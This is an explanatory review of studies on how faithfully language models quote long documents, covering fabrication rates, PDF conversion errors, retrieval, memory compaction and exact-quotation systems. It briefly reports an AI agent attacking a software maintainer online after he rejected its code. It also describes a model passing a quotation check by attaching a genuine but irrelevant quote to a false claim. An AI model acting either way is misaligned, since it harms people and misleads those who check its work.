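This experiment is weak evidence of how accurately models quote one sentence from a long report. The output grew with the input, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes, whereas a quotation from a 300-page report can be as short as one from a 3-page memo. Repetitive text is also unusually hard to copy. The results are more relevant to quoting a whole chapter or a long table. Misplacing "apples" in a 10,000-word text would barely lower the similarity score, but Chroma recorded the position of the odd word separately.

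Models that reason before answering also copy from the source while they work. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arithmetic problems that needed 10 to 20 steps, with the relevant numbers scattered among irrelevant descriptions. They measured copying as the n-gram overlap between the prompt and each reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. As the prompt grew from 8K to 64K tokens, the three-word overlap rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that copied least.

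Overlap measures how much of a model's trace matches the prompt, so it can rise without the copying becoming more accurate. An overlap of 70.8% leaves 29.2% of the runs unmatched. Some of these may be the model's own arithmetic and others may be miscopied numbers, but the measure does not distinguish between them. A model that copied twice as much, with the same error rate per word, would make twice as many copying errors and could still have a higher overlap. A longer prompt also contains more distinct three-word runs, so a few more will match by chance. But chance cannot explain most of the copying, because more than half of the ten-word runs in Qwen3.5-9B's traces matched the prompt at 64K.

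With 64K prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate when it copied heavily from the prompt. It solved 55–64% of the problems with ten-word overlap below 40%. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and its traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so problem difficulty doesn't fully explain it. In correct answers, more of the copied text came from the relevant parts of the prompt and less from the irrelevant descriptions, which suggests that the main challenge was finding the right numbers rather than copying them.

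### When the document does not contain the answer

Sometimes a user asks for a clause that the contract doesn't have. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested a similar situation with 35 open-weight models, using about 172 billion tokens. Software wrote the documents from a database of invented facts, so Roig knew the right answer to every question. Some were trap questions, which asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model answered with made-up information.

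The table gives the rates for five models as percentages, followed by the average for the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths. Each model's rate is its lowest across four temperature settings.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
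| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44 | 52.22 | 52.09 |
| Average of eleven models | 23.6 | 26.6 | 39.1 |

Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200K, but GLM 4.5, the best model at 32K, was not tested at that length. It is fairer to compare only the eleven models tested at all three lengths. Their average rose by only three points between 32K and 128K, and three of them improved. The average then jumped at 200K, where all eleven did worse than at 32K. GLM 4.6 alone accounts for more than a third of the overall rise, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The study also leaves out the leading closed models.

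These are rates of fabricated answers, and Roig did not ask for or score quotations. But a model that invents an answer has no genuine passage to support it, so if the user demands a quotation, the model can make one up or quote a real passage about something else. A string search would catch only the made-up one. Demanding a quotation could also reduce fabricated answers, if a model that finds nothing to quote is more likely to reply that the document doesn't cover the point. Roig's experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

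A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often it invents answers. With a context of 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about single documents but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions.

Roig's longer inputs also contained more documents, which presumably resembled one another because they were all written from templates. When a detail was missing from one document, a model may sometimes have taken it from a similar one nearby. Some of the rise in fabrication could therefore come from models confusing similar documents. A model that made this mistake when quoting would credit real text to the wrong document.

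### Length alone and exact wording

There is good evidence that a longer source makes some models more likely to choose the wrong passage or to answer without any support. It is still unclear whether it also makes a model miscopy a sentence that it has correctly found, because none of these studies keeps the quoted passage the same, varies only the amount of text around it, and scores the exact wording. Chroma's tests with inserted sentences and L-CiteEval's tests with padded sources meet the first two conditions, but they score answers and citations. MRCR does compare wording, but its average combines wrong choices with copying errors.

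A fairly simple direct test would be to ask a model to quote a numbered clause from a two-page extract, then from the full 200K-token contract, and count the exact matches. Giving the clause number would make the clause easy to find, so most of any difference would come from copying. The test would need to be large, because current models rarely misquote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,300 quotations at each length. The long half would use about 460 million input tokens, less than 0.3% of what Roig used. Those tokens would cost about $4,600 at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million.

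## How file conversion, retrieval and summaries change what is quoted

Most of the tests so far gave the model clean text, but reports, contracts and judgments usually circulate as PDF files, which software has to convert to text before a model can quote them. Retrieval may then pass on only a few pieces of that text, and in a long session the model may end up working from its own notes. If any of these steps changes the wording, the model can misquote the document even when it copies the text it was given exactly.

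### From the page to the text

A PDF records where each character's shape goes on the page. Most PDFs also contain a hidden text layer that records which letter each shape represents, and a conversion program can read the text from it. A scanned page is only a picture, so the program has to recognise the letters by their shapes, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Newer tools instead give a language model an image of the page.

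Page layout causes many conversion errors. When a word breaks at the end of a line, the conversion program has to keep or remove the hyphen, and the wrong choice can turn "re-sign" into "resign". On a two-column page, a program that reads straight across will mix lines from unrelated sentences. A footnote mark can become an ordinary digit, so that "30" with a raised 2 becomes "302", and the note can land in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. Numbers in a table can lose the headings that explain them.

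*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows errors that conversion tools made on clean pages, including a changed paragraph number in a legal text, a pressure value wrong by six orders of magnitude, and an extra digit that made a software timeout ten times longer. *ParseBench-2* (2026) grades such errors by severity and counts a dropped or added "not", a wrong digit, and a misspelled name as critical. It also lists the loss of three to eight consecutive words, which happens when software skips a line inside a paragraph.

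If the conversion drops a "not" from a sentence, a model that copies the sentence faithfully will reverse the advice. The quotation will also pass matching tests, because the checking program normally searches the same converted text. The guideline study has this limitation because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the guidelines' tables and figures. A quotation from a table passed if it matched that transcription, even if the transcription was wrong.

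### A 317-page test of conversion tools

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* measures how often conversion changes the words. The consortium works on accessible publishing, where a conversion error means a blind reader hears different words from those on the page. The test document was the final report of the Canadian commission on the mass shooting that began in Portapique, Nova Scotia, in April 2020.

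The testers had Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 transcribe the report's pages. They also exported the report's text layer with Adobe Acrobat and treated it as the correct version. They paired paragraphs of at least 100 characters from the two versions, left out the tables, and compared each pair word by word. The versions differed in 3.34% of the roughly 70,000 words compared.

When the testers checked the differences against the printed pages, they found that most of the errors were in the text layer, which had been treated as the correct version. It contained about 478 words with stray line-break hyphens, such as "estab-lished", and about 175 in which a capital V, I or X had become lower case, as in "COvID-19". A few other words had run together or lost letters. These errors account for about 660 differences, but a rate of 3.34% over 70,000 words implies about 2,300, so the published breakdown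 doesn't explain many of them.

Gemini itself had made four changes. It corrected two mistakes in the report ("theme" to "them" and "came" to "come"), respelled a Mi'kmaq place name, and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac". The testers then told Gemini to transcribe character by character and correct nothing. In five new runs, it made between zero and two changes per run, and the changes were not always the same.

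The table gives the confirmed errors for the other tools as well. Seven errors in 70,000 words is a rate of one per 10,000.

| Tool | What it reads | Confirmed errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | text layer | the same faults as Acrobat | COVID → COvID |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | page image, without a language model | 7, or 1 with French enabled | Utøya → Utoya |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | page image | 4, or 0–2 per run with the verbatim instruction | Mae → Mac |
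| Marker | page image | 7 in every run, plus misread letters in some | denturist → dentist |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | page image | 8–12 per run | disserved → dissolved |
| Mistral OCR | page image | one place name wrong 3–5 times per run, plus a few other changes | Portapique → Portuguese |
| Equalify Reflow | text layer and page image | 1 in every run, up to 3 paraphrases, and about 260 changed quotation marks | firehall → firehouse |

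Text-layer faults were far more common than silent edits. There were 660 in 70,000 words, so a 30-word quotation has about a 25% chance of containing one, compared with about 0.3% for one of Marker's seven silent edits. But a reader will notice "COvID" and work out what it should be, whereas "dentist" looks normal even where the original said "denturist", a person who makes dentures and is not a dentist. Equalify Reflow, which has the model Claude edit each page, also changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" in one of its five runs.

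These figures come from a single report with a text layer and clear page images. They don't cover poor scans, or tables, where a wrong digit is more likely to matter and harder to spot.

The test also shows that a string search can reject a correct quotation or accept a wrong one. If a model reads "estab-lished" in the text layer and quotes "established", it has quoted the page correctly but fails an exact match. A model that reads Marker's output and quotes "dentist" passes the match, even though it misquotes the report. A second conversion by a different method would expose both problems. The DAISY Consortium did something similar to confirm the errors it found, checking each suspicious word against the output of tools that contain no language model.

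### Which tools correct the source

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested whether 15 systems correct misspelled words when they transcribe a page. The researchers scrambled the middle letters of some words, writing "sdanartd" for "standard", and printed the result as a clear page. They then measured how often each system's errors on the scrambled words restored the original word. Two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, never restored it, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini restored it in 24.0% of its errors, and olmOCR, a model built for transcription, in 58.6%.

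The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but the table they come from has no category for words transcribed correctly. olmOCR got fewer than 5% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored at most about 3% of them. More surprisingly, Qwen3-VL-4B made errors in 2.93% of the unscrambled words on pages that also contained scrambled ones, compared with 0.40% of words on clean pages. A model may therefore misquote even the correct sentences on a badly typed page.

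Models are inconsistent about what they correct. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". So a transcript that keeps one of the original misspellings may not be verbatim elsewhere.

### How retrieval cuts and ranks the text

Conversion errors also make passages harder to find. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) ran retrieval on text from PaddleOCR-VL and on a correct version of the same pages. On pages with several columns, retrieval found 19.57 percentage points less of the needed material with the OCR text, and answer accuracy was 31.95 points lower. For tables that continue across pages, the losses were 11.10 and 22.03 points.

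Before retrieval can select anything, software cuts the text into chunks. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, uses a common method, a window of 512 characters that overlaps the previous one by 100. The overlap protects short passages that fall on a boundary. If chunks are W characters long and overlap by O, a new one starts every W − O characters. A passage of L characters fits inside a chunk if it starts no more than W − L characters into it. So for passages longer than the overlap but no longer than a chunk:

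share of passages that stay whole = (W − L) / (W − O)

Claude Opus 5's quotations in the guideline study averaged 176 characters. About 82% of passages that long (336/412) would stay whole, although An's software moves the boundaries to line breaks, which changes the figure somewhat. Without overlap, 66% would stay whole.

Splitting a document into chunks can be dangerous when it separates a rule from its condition. In the invented guideline sentence used earlier, older patients should not take both drugs "unless the clinic's pharmacist checks potassium every 2–4 weeks". If a chunk ends just before "unless", the model can quote an absolute prohibition word for word because the exception was not in the text it received. Splitting at section boundaries, as in the guideline study, avoids most such breaks but produces larger chunks.

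The software then ranks the pieces. BM25, a standard word-matching method, gives a piece credit for each word it shares with the question, with more credit for rare words. Embedding methods compare meanings instead. A model turns the question and each piece into lists of numbers, q and c, and the software ranks the pieces by the angle between them:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

A third option is to have a language model choose from short summaries. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on their 222 questions. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the method returned the section the question came from.

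| Method | Sections returned | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 5 | 72.5 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 10 | 80.6 |
| Embeddings | 5 | 79.7 |
| Embeddings | 10 | 89.2 |
| Selection by GLM-4.7 Flash | 3.3 on average | 70.7 |
| Selection by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.2 on average | 91.9 |
| Selection by Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 on average | 93.2 |

The researchers call these rates conservative, because another section may answer the question equally well and still count as a miss. But the questions were written from the sections, so they probably match the wording of the guidelines more closely than a busy clinician's questions would.

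DeepSeek V4 Flash supplied the sections for the main experiment and, judging by its hit rate, missed the intended section for about 18 questions. A model can copy perfectly from whatever sections it is given, so the perfect compliance rates in that experiment are not evidence that retrieval found the best passage.

Questions that need several passages are much harder for retrieval. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks and asked questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten best-ranked chunks included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The 19% is roughly what we would expect if retrieval found each fact independently. With an 82% chance of finding at least one fact, it would find both facts for 33% of two-fact questions and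 all three for 8% of three-fact questions.

The same problem occurs in contracts when one clause sets a deadline in "Business Days" and another, forty pages away, defines the term. Retrieval could easily return the deadline without the definition.

### Quoting from the whole document or from retrieved pieces

If a document fits in the context window, a developer can skip retrieval. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Attribute or Abstain*, giving five models six kinds of task with documents averaging about 1,300 to 8,500 words. In one arrangement, the model read the whole document and cited numbered paragraphs or sentences as it answered. In another, software first retrieved a few of these paragraphs or sentences, and the model saw only those. In a third, the model answered from the whole document, and software then looked for supporting passages.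 The evidence score, out of 100, averages measures of whether the evidence matched what human annotators had marked or whether it supported the answer.

| Model | Cites directly | Retrieval first | Evidence found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.33 | 44.00 | 47.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.33 | 45.00 | 48.33 |
| Flan-T5-XL (trained for the tasks) | 68.33 | 54.83 | 57.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.33 | 44.50 | 46.17 |
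| Longchat 7B | 10.50 | 36.33 | 40.50 |

The stronger models did best when they cited directly from the whole document. The two small models that had not been trained for the tasks did this poorly and did better with evidence found afterwards. For most tasks, retrieval returned only two passages. More passages would presumably have narrowed the gap.

All these models are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations later, and found that retrieval quality mattered most in both. Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models on questions about scientific papers in a collection of eleven. Each question identified its paper by an author's name or a few words of the title. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher with all eleven papers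 in the context window than with the three best-ranked paragraphs. Their advantage over the better of two retrieval formats was 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That test had only 38 answerable questions, so a difference of 0.05 equals about two answers. But three open-weight models showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24 in a larger test of 200 questions, some of them unanswerable. The same researchers report much bigger gaps on the news articles, 26 to 34 percentage points. They warn against treating this as a fair comparison, because the whole-document version included every article needed for the answer, while retrieval had to search all 609.

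The scientific papers were difficult partly because a paragraph rarely names the paper's author or title. When the researchers added the title and abstract to the retrieved paragraphs, four of the five models improved. A system that quotes from a collection of similar contracts should likewise keep the title with every chunk, or the model may credit a clause to the wrong contract. Models that relied on retrieval declined to answer 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% for the others. For quotations, declining is better than answering wrongly because it doesn't attribute false words to anyone.

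In these studies, the models cited passages by number, and none of the studies scored exact wording. Their results favour supplying the whole document when the model is strong and a single document fits in its context window, although with a long input the model may choose the wrong passage. Large collections still need retrieval, and it seems wise to retrieve generously and in whole sections.

### Summaries and agent memory

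An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files and using tools. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that when the agent's context window fills up, widely used agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex CLI ask a model to summarise the work so far, then discard the rest and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives the discarded information in later steps.

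*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that Codex CLI uses to request a summary. It asks for a concise handoff summary with progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and "any critical data, examples, or references", but does not ask for exact wording. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, and those are often the reason for quoting a technical document.

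An agent can lose this kind of detail without scoring lower on its tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three rules through repeated compactions. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, yet for two models with million-token windows, compacting earlier or later made no meaningful difference to task scores. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found larger drops in task success under aggressive compaction. On tasks that an agent had reliably solved before, its success rate afterwards ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%, depending on which model wrote the summary. Both papers measure whether the agent finishes its task, which it could do without being able to quote the source accurately.

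One study compared two versions of a memory system for long conversations. One version stored verbatim chunks of the conversations, and the other stored facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted from them. The rest of the system was the same. The system answered 43.9% of 699 questions correctly with the chunks and 28.0% with the extracted notes. With the entire conversation in the context window, the figure was 59.9%. These percentages don't measure how accurately the system quoted, because a separate model judged the answers and accepted paraphrases.

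A smaller experiment by An comes closer to testing exact wording. It planted facts in artificial conversations and asked for them after the system had compressed the early part. Answers matched exactly for 14.0% of the questions when the system used summaries and 91.0% when it used stored text. In An's example, a programmer writes "Please use type hints everywhere", and a summary reduces this to a preference for type hints, losing the word "everywhere" that made it a rule.

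Extracted notes produced 93.0% exact matches in this experiment because each note included a verbatim excerpt. Notes can therefore preserve wording if the model copies it while it still has the source. This works only for passages the model selected, and the planted facts were unusually easy to recognise. Once the source is gone, the model can quote any other passage exactly only from its training memory or by luck.

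The obvious remedy is to keep the document on disk and have the agent reopen it before quoting. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that saving the full earlier context to a file did not consistently improve task scores. This is only weak evidence against reopening the document for quotations, since the file would still contain the exact words.

### Ars Technica's retraction

On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had written on his blog about an AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code. On 15 February, Ars Technica admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" that were attributed to someone who had not said them.

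In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the quotations an article attributed to him "never existed". One was a warning that agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". His blog blocks AI tools from reading it. He guesses that the article's writers asked a chatbot for quotes, or for the whole article, and that it invented some quotes when it could not open the page.

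The reporter who took responsibility gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He said he had tried to extract verbatim passages from the blog post with an AI tool, which refused to process it. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. By his account, the model did receive the source, and the false quotations began as paraphrases in his notes. He did not check them against the blog before publication, though a search would have shown that the sentences weren't there.

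## Systems built to guarantee exact wording

A search of Shambaugh's blog would have caught the false quotations before Ars Technica published them. Developers can build such a search into the software around a model, or change how the model quotes so that it cannot depart from the source. Either way, the guarantee covers only the software's copy of the text, so a quotation from a badly converted PDF can match that copy and still differ from the printed page.

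### Quote, check and retry

The simplest method works with any model. The developer gives the model the document and a prompt that asks for quotations in a fixed format. A program then checks each quotation in the model's answer against the document. If one fails, the program can delete it, replace it with the nearest passage in the source, or tell the model that the words are not there and ask it to try again. If the program also checks the repaired quotations and deletes any that still fail, every quotation it displays matches the source under the chosen matching rule.

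Deleting quotations that fail the check leaves some claims without evidence. In the guideline study, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of claims with a citation and the share with a quotation that passed the check. These were 99.8% and 98.3% for GPT-5.4, so deleting the failed quotations would remove the evidence for only 1.5% of its claims. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they were 74.8% and 56.5%, so deletion would remove the evidence for 18.3% of claims.

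Retrying a failed quotation is unlikely to work as well as it would if the attempts were independent. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.6% of quotations, so two independent attempts would both fail only 0.07% of the time (0.026²). But a misspelling in the source will probably cause the same error again, and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will repeat its mistake exactly if the prompt hasn't changed. Showing the model its failed quotation beside the closest source passage should help.

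A more serious problem is that the program checks only the wording. Suppose a model writes that older patients should take both drugs, and quotes the invented guideline sentence without its "not". The program rejects the quotation. The model should then remove the claim, but it can also pass the check by quoting "the clinic's pharmacist checks potassium every 2–4 weeks" instead. That quotation is exact but has no bearing on whether patients should take the drugs. The false claim now has a genuine quotation attached, so a string search can no longer catch the problem.

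The retry prompt should therefore let the model withdraw a claim, and a person or another model has to check that any new passage supports the claim. A second search can help if it looks for missing evidence. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for such evidence, it found some for most of Claude Opus 5's partly supported claims.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested automatic replacement on two small open models. Their software replaced an inexact quotation with the most similar snippet in the cited document if the two had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. The guideline sentence and the version without "not" have a similarity of 19/20, so the software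 would restore the missing word. The quotation would then contradict the model's claim, a contradiction that a reader could at least notice.

The researchers also tested constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating words that depart from the source. The table shows their results averaged over three sets of questions. The evidence score, out of 100, measures how much the quotations overlap with passages marked as the right evidence. The second score estimates how close each quotation is in meaning to the claim it accompanies.

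| Model | Method | Evidence score | Closeness to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt alone | 8.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacing near misses | 38.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Constrained decoding | 33.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompt alone | 19.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Replacing near misses | 30.9 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Constrained decoding | 26.0 | 72.1 |

Both methods brought the quotations closer to the right evidence. Qwen's quotations also moved further from its claims, which would be expected if genuine passages had replaced invented ones beside claims that the source didn't support. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe this loss as a general drawback of the two methods, but Gemma's quotations moved closer to its claims on average. A lower closeness score isn't always bad, since an invented quotation can fit its claim perfectly.

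### Pointer citations

In a pointer citation system, software numbers the sentences of the document and gives the model the numbered text. After each claim, the model writes a sentence number or a range instead of the quoted words, and the software inserts those sentences from the document. The inserted words are exact, and the reader also learns where they come from.

However, if the model writes 143 instead of 142, the software prints a genuine sentence that may be irrelevant, and a string search will not catch the error. In the veterinary audit, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the wrong line numbers for between 5% and 6% of its excerpts even though it had copied them exactly. Software that relied on the line numbers alone would have printed the wrong text for those excerpts. A developer could guard against this by asking the model for both the sentence number and the sentence's first few words, then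 checking that they match.

Models can learn to point accurately to passages in a source. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) automatically produced 44,600 training examples from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A model wrote a question and answer about a long text, and software used the answer to retrieve 128-token chunks of the text. The model then cited the relevant chunks and narrowed each citation to particular sentences. The researchers discarded examples with too few citations and trained two small open models on the rest.

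The table shows the results on a test with questions about long documents. Citation F1 combines GPT-4o's judgments of how fully the cited sentences supported each statement and what share of the citations were relevant. The last column gives the average length of a cited passage.

| Model | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 |
| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 |
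| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without this training | 19.7 | 100 |

GPT-4o's citations covered about six sentences each, so the reader had to find the relevant one. Having to cite also lowered its correctness score from 78.2 to 69.4, while LongCite-8B's score rose from 67.6 to 71.7 with citations. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably cite more accurately, even without special training.

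Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a commercial version. A developer sends plain text, a PDF or a set of ready-made blocks, and Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude gives locations in an internal format, which the software converts into the cited text and its position. The position is a character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF and a block range for blocks. In a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the citation for the colour of the grass starts at character 0 and ends just before character 20. The developer is not charged output tokens for the cited text.

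The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents, but the November version omits that sentence. The November version also says that when developers extract several facts at once, a fact may come back without a citation, and that a prompt asking only for structured data may yield few citations or none. The earlier guarantee did not cover relevance, because a pointer to the wrong sentence is still valid.

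Two worked examples in Anthropic's *Citations* (2024) show other limits. In the first, Claude answers questions about a PDF of a research paper, and the citations contain "selfimprovement" and "nonevasive" because the extracted text had an invisible character where the page had a hyphen at the end of a line. Claude's own sentences, which are not guaranteed to match the source, spell both words correctly.

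In the second example, a shop's support assistant tells a customer to expect an email with "your tracking number". The cited help page has "a tracking number" and puts the clauses in the other order. This is fine as a paraphrase, but the guarantee covers only the attached citation. A program still has to check any text the model puts in quotation marks in its own prose.

Claude cannot cite less than a full sentence of a PDF or plain text file. The quotation therefore keeps a condition such as "unless the clinic's pharmacist checks potassium" if it is in the same sentence, but may omit it if it is in the next one. Citations can be much longer when a developer supplies text already divided into blocks. In worked examples that treat each help article as one block, the citation is the whole article. Claude can't cite scanned PDFs without a text layer, so a developer must run OCR first, and the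 software will then copy any OCR errors into the quotations.

Anthropic reports that in its tests the feature was more accurate and more complete than asking for quotations in a prompt, but gives no figures. Developers can build a similar system around any capable model by numbering a document's sentences and writing a short lookup program.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, the model writes the quotation while software blocks any token that would depart from the source. This requires changing the model's token probabilities, so the developer usually has to run an open model or use a provider that offers the feature.

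Suppose the source is this invented text, and each word or full stop is one token:

> Check potassium weekly. Stop the drug if potassium rises.

The software first builds an index of where each token occurs. "Potassium" is at positions 2 and 9, the full stop is at 4 and 11, and every other token occurs once. When the model opens a quotation, it may start with any word in the source. The software then tracks every position in the source where the text quoted so far could end. It allows only the tokens that follow those positions, or the mark that closes the quotation.

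| Quotation so far | Possible end positions | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| potassium | 2, 9 | "weekly", "rises" or close |
| Check | 1 | "potassium" or close |
| Check potassium | 2 | "weekly" or close |
| Check potassium weekly | 3 | full stop or close |

Suppose that after "Check potassium" the model gives "daily" a probability of 70%, "weekly" 20% and the closing mark 5%, with the remaining 5% spread over other tokens. The software sets the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

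new probability of a token = its old probability / total old probability of the allowed tokens

"Weekly" now has a probability of 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and the closing mark has 20%. "Daily" has become impossible.

The software must track the whole quotation, not just its last word. Otherwise, if the source contains "Check potassium" and "potassium rises" separately, the software would allow the fabricated instruction "Check potassium rises". It should also require quotations to start and end at word boundaries. Otherwise, if a model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", a quotation could begin at "safe".

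These rules can still produce a poor quotation. The model in this example gave "daily" a high probability, so it may already have written that potassium should be checked every day, in which case the exact quotation would contradict that advice. If the software samples at random, the quotation also has a one in five chance of stopping at "Check potassium", which is genuine but useless.

DeepMind used constrained decoding in GopherCite, an early system for answering questions with verified quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the results. The model then wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation, separated by reserved symbols. Constrained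 decoding allowed any token in the claim, but required the title to match one of the documents and the quotation to be an unbroken run of their text.

The researchers first prompted Gopher with a few examples to generate answers for training. Human raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and the researchers trained Gopher briefly on the good ones. After that, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint. The researchers also trained a smaller model on 33,242 human comparisons to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. They could use this "reward model" to choose the best of many candidate answers, and they also used it in further training, where they penalised quotations that did not match the source. They still needed the penalty because their constraint software was an unfinished prototype.

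Raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation, with margins of error of six or seven points. On the factual questions, choosing among 64 candidates raised the score to 80% from 50.4% for the same model's first answer. Answers and evidence selected by people scored 83.5%.

Exact wording alone achieved little in an earlier stage of the project. Before any training, Gopher's answers to the explanatory questions met the standard only 20.7% of the time when it wrote its own quotations under the constraint, compared with 42.1% when software instead picked the source sentences most similar to the answer. Both methods produced exact wording, so the difference probably came from the choice of passage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second method always showed raters two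 more sentences than the answer contained.

GopherCite wrote the claim first and then had to find a quotation for it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order. In one version of its method, the model copies relevant passages under constrained decoding, groups them, and then writes a sentence from each group. The model could still misstate the passages in the sentences it writes.

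A plain constraint also doesn't determine when a quotation should end. CopyGen, the copying software that Zhang and colleagues built in *When Copying Is Hard*, addresses this. When the model's latest words match a run of the source, a small trained component decides whether to start copying and proposes a length. A second component raises or lowers each proposed token's source margin, which is its lead over the best alternative. The software checks the tokens in order and stops at the first one whose adjusted margin is too small. The adjustment can keep a correct token that the model scored slightly below an alternative, or end a quotation that would have run on. CopyGen made the small models much more accurate, but it can't fully guarantee exact wording because it returns to ordinary generation when it accepts no proposal.

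*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tests models on a simpler task than quotation, choosing an item from a long list. With 500 to 5,000 items, unconstrained models named an item on the list 84–98% of the time, and constrained models always did. The constrained models were also the most accurate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that constraints don't usually push a model into worse choices on this task.

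### Span extraction

Span extraction responds to a question by showing parts of the source text instead of writing an answer. A classifier estimates how likely each token in a passage is to be useful evidence for answering the question, and software displays the stretches that score above a threshold. The wording is exact because the software copies it directly from the passage, but the classifier can select the wrong stretches or start or end them in the wrong place.

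In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied VerbatimRAG, a system of this kind, to more than 114,000 computational linguistics papers. They trained a 150-million-parameter classifier on about 21,000 question-chunk pairs in which a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had marked the evidence. They tested the classifier on 100 pairs they had marked by hand, including 53 in which the chunk contained nothing relevant.

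Precision is the share of displayed words that the annotators had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the system displayed. Word-level F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives each model's best result.

| Extractor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
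| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Nemotron 120B | 34.1 | 50.9 | 40.9 |

Every word the classifier displays is in the paper, so its F1 of 53.6 does not indicate misquoting. The score is low because the classifier missed more than half of the marked words, and about a third of the words it displayed were unmarked. People would also disagree about what to mark. For one question, the annotators chose 92 characters from a 4,700-character chunk, but about three quarters of another chunk.

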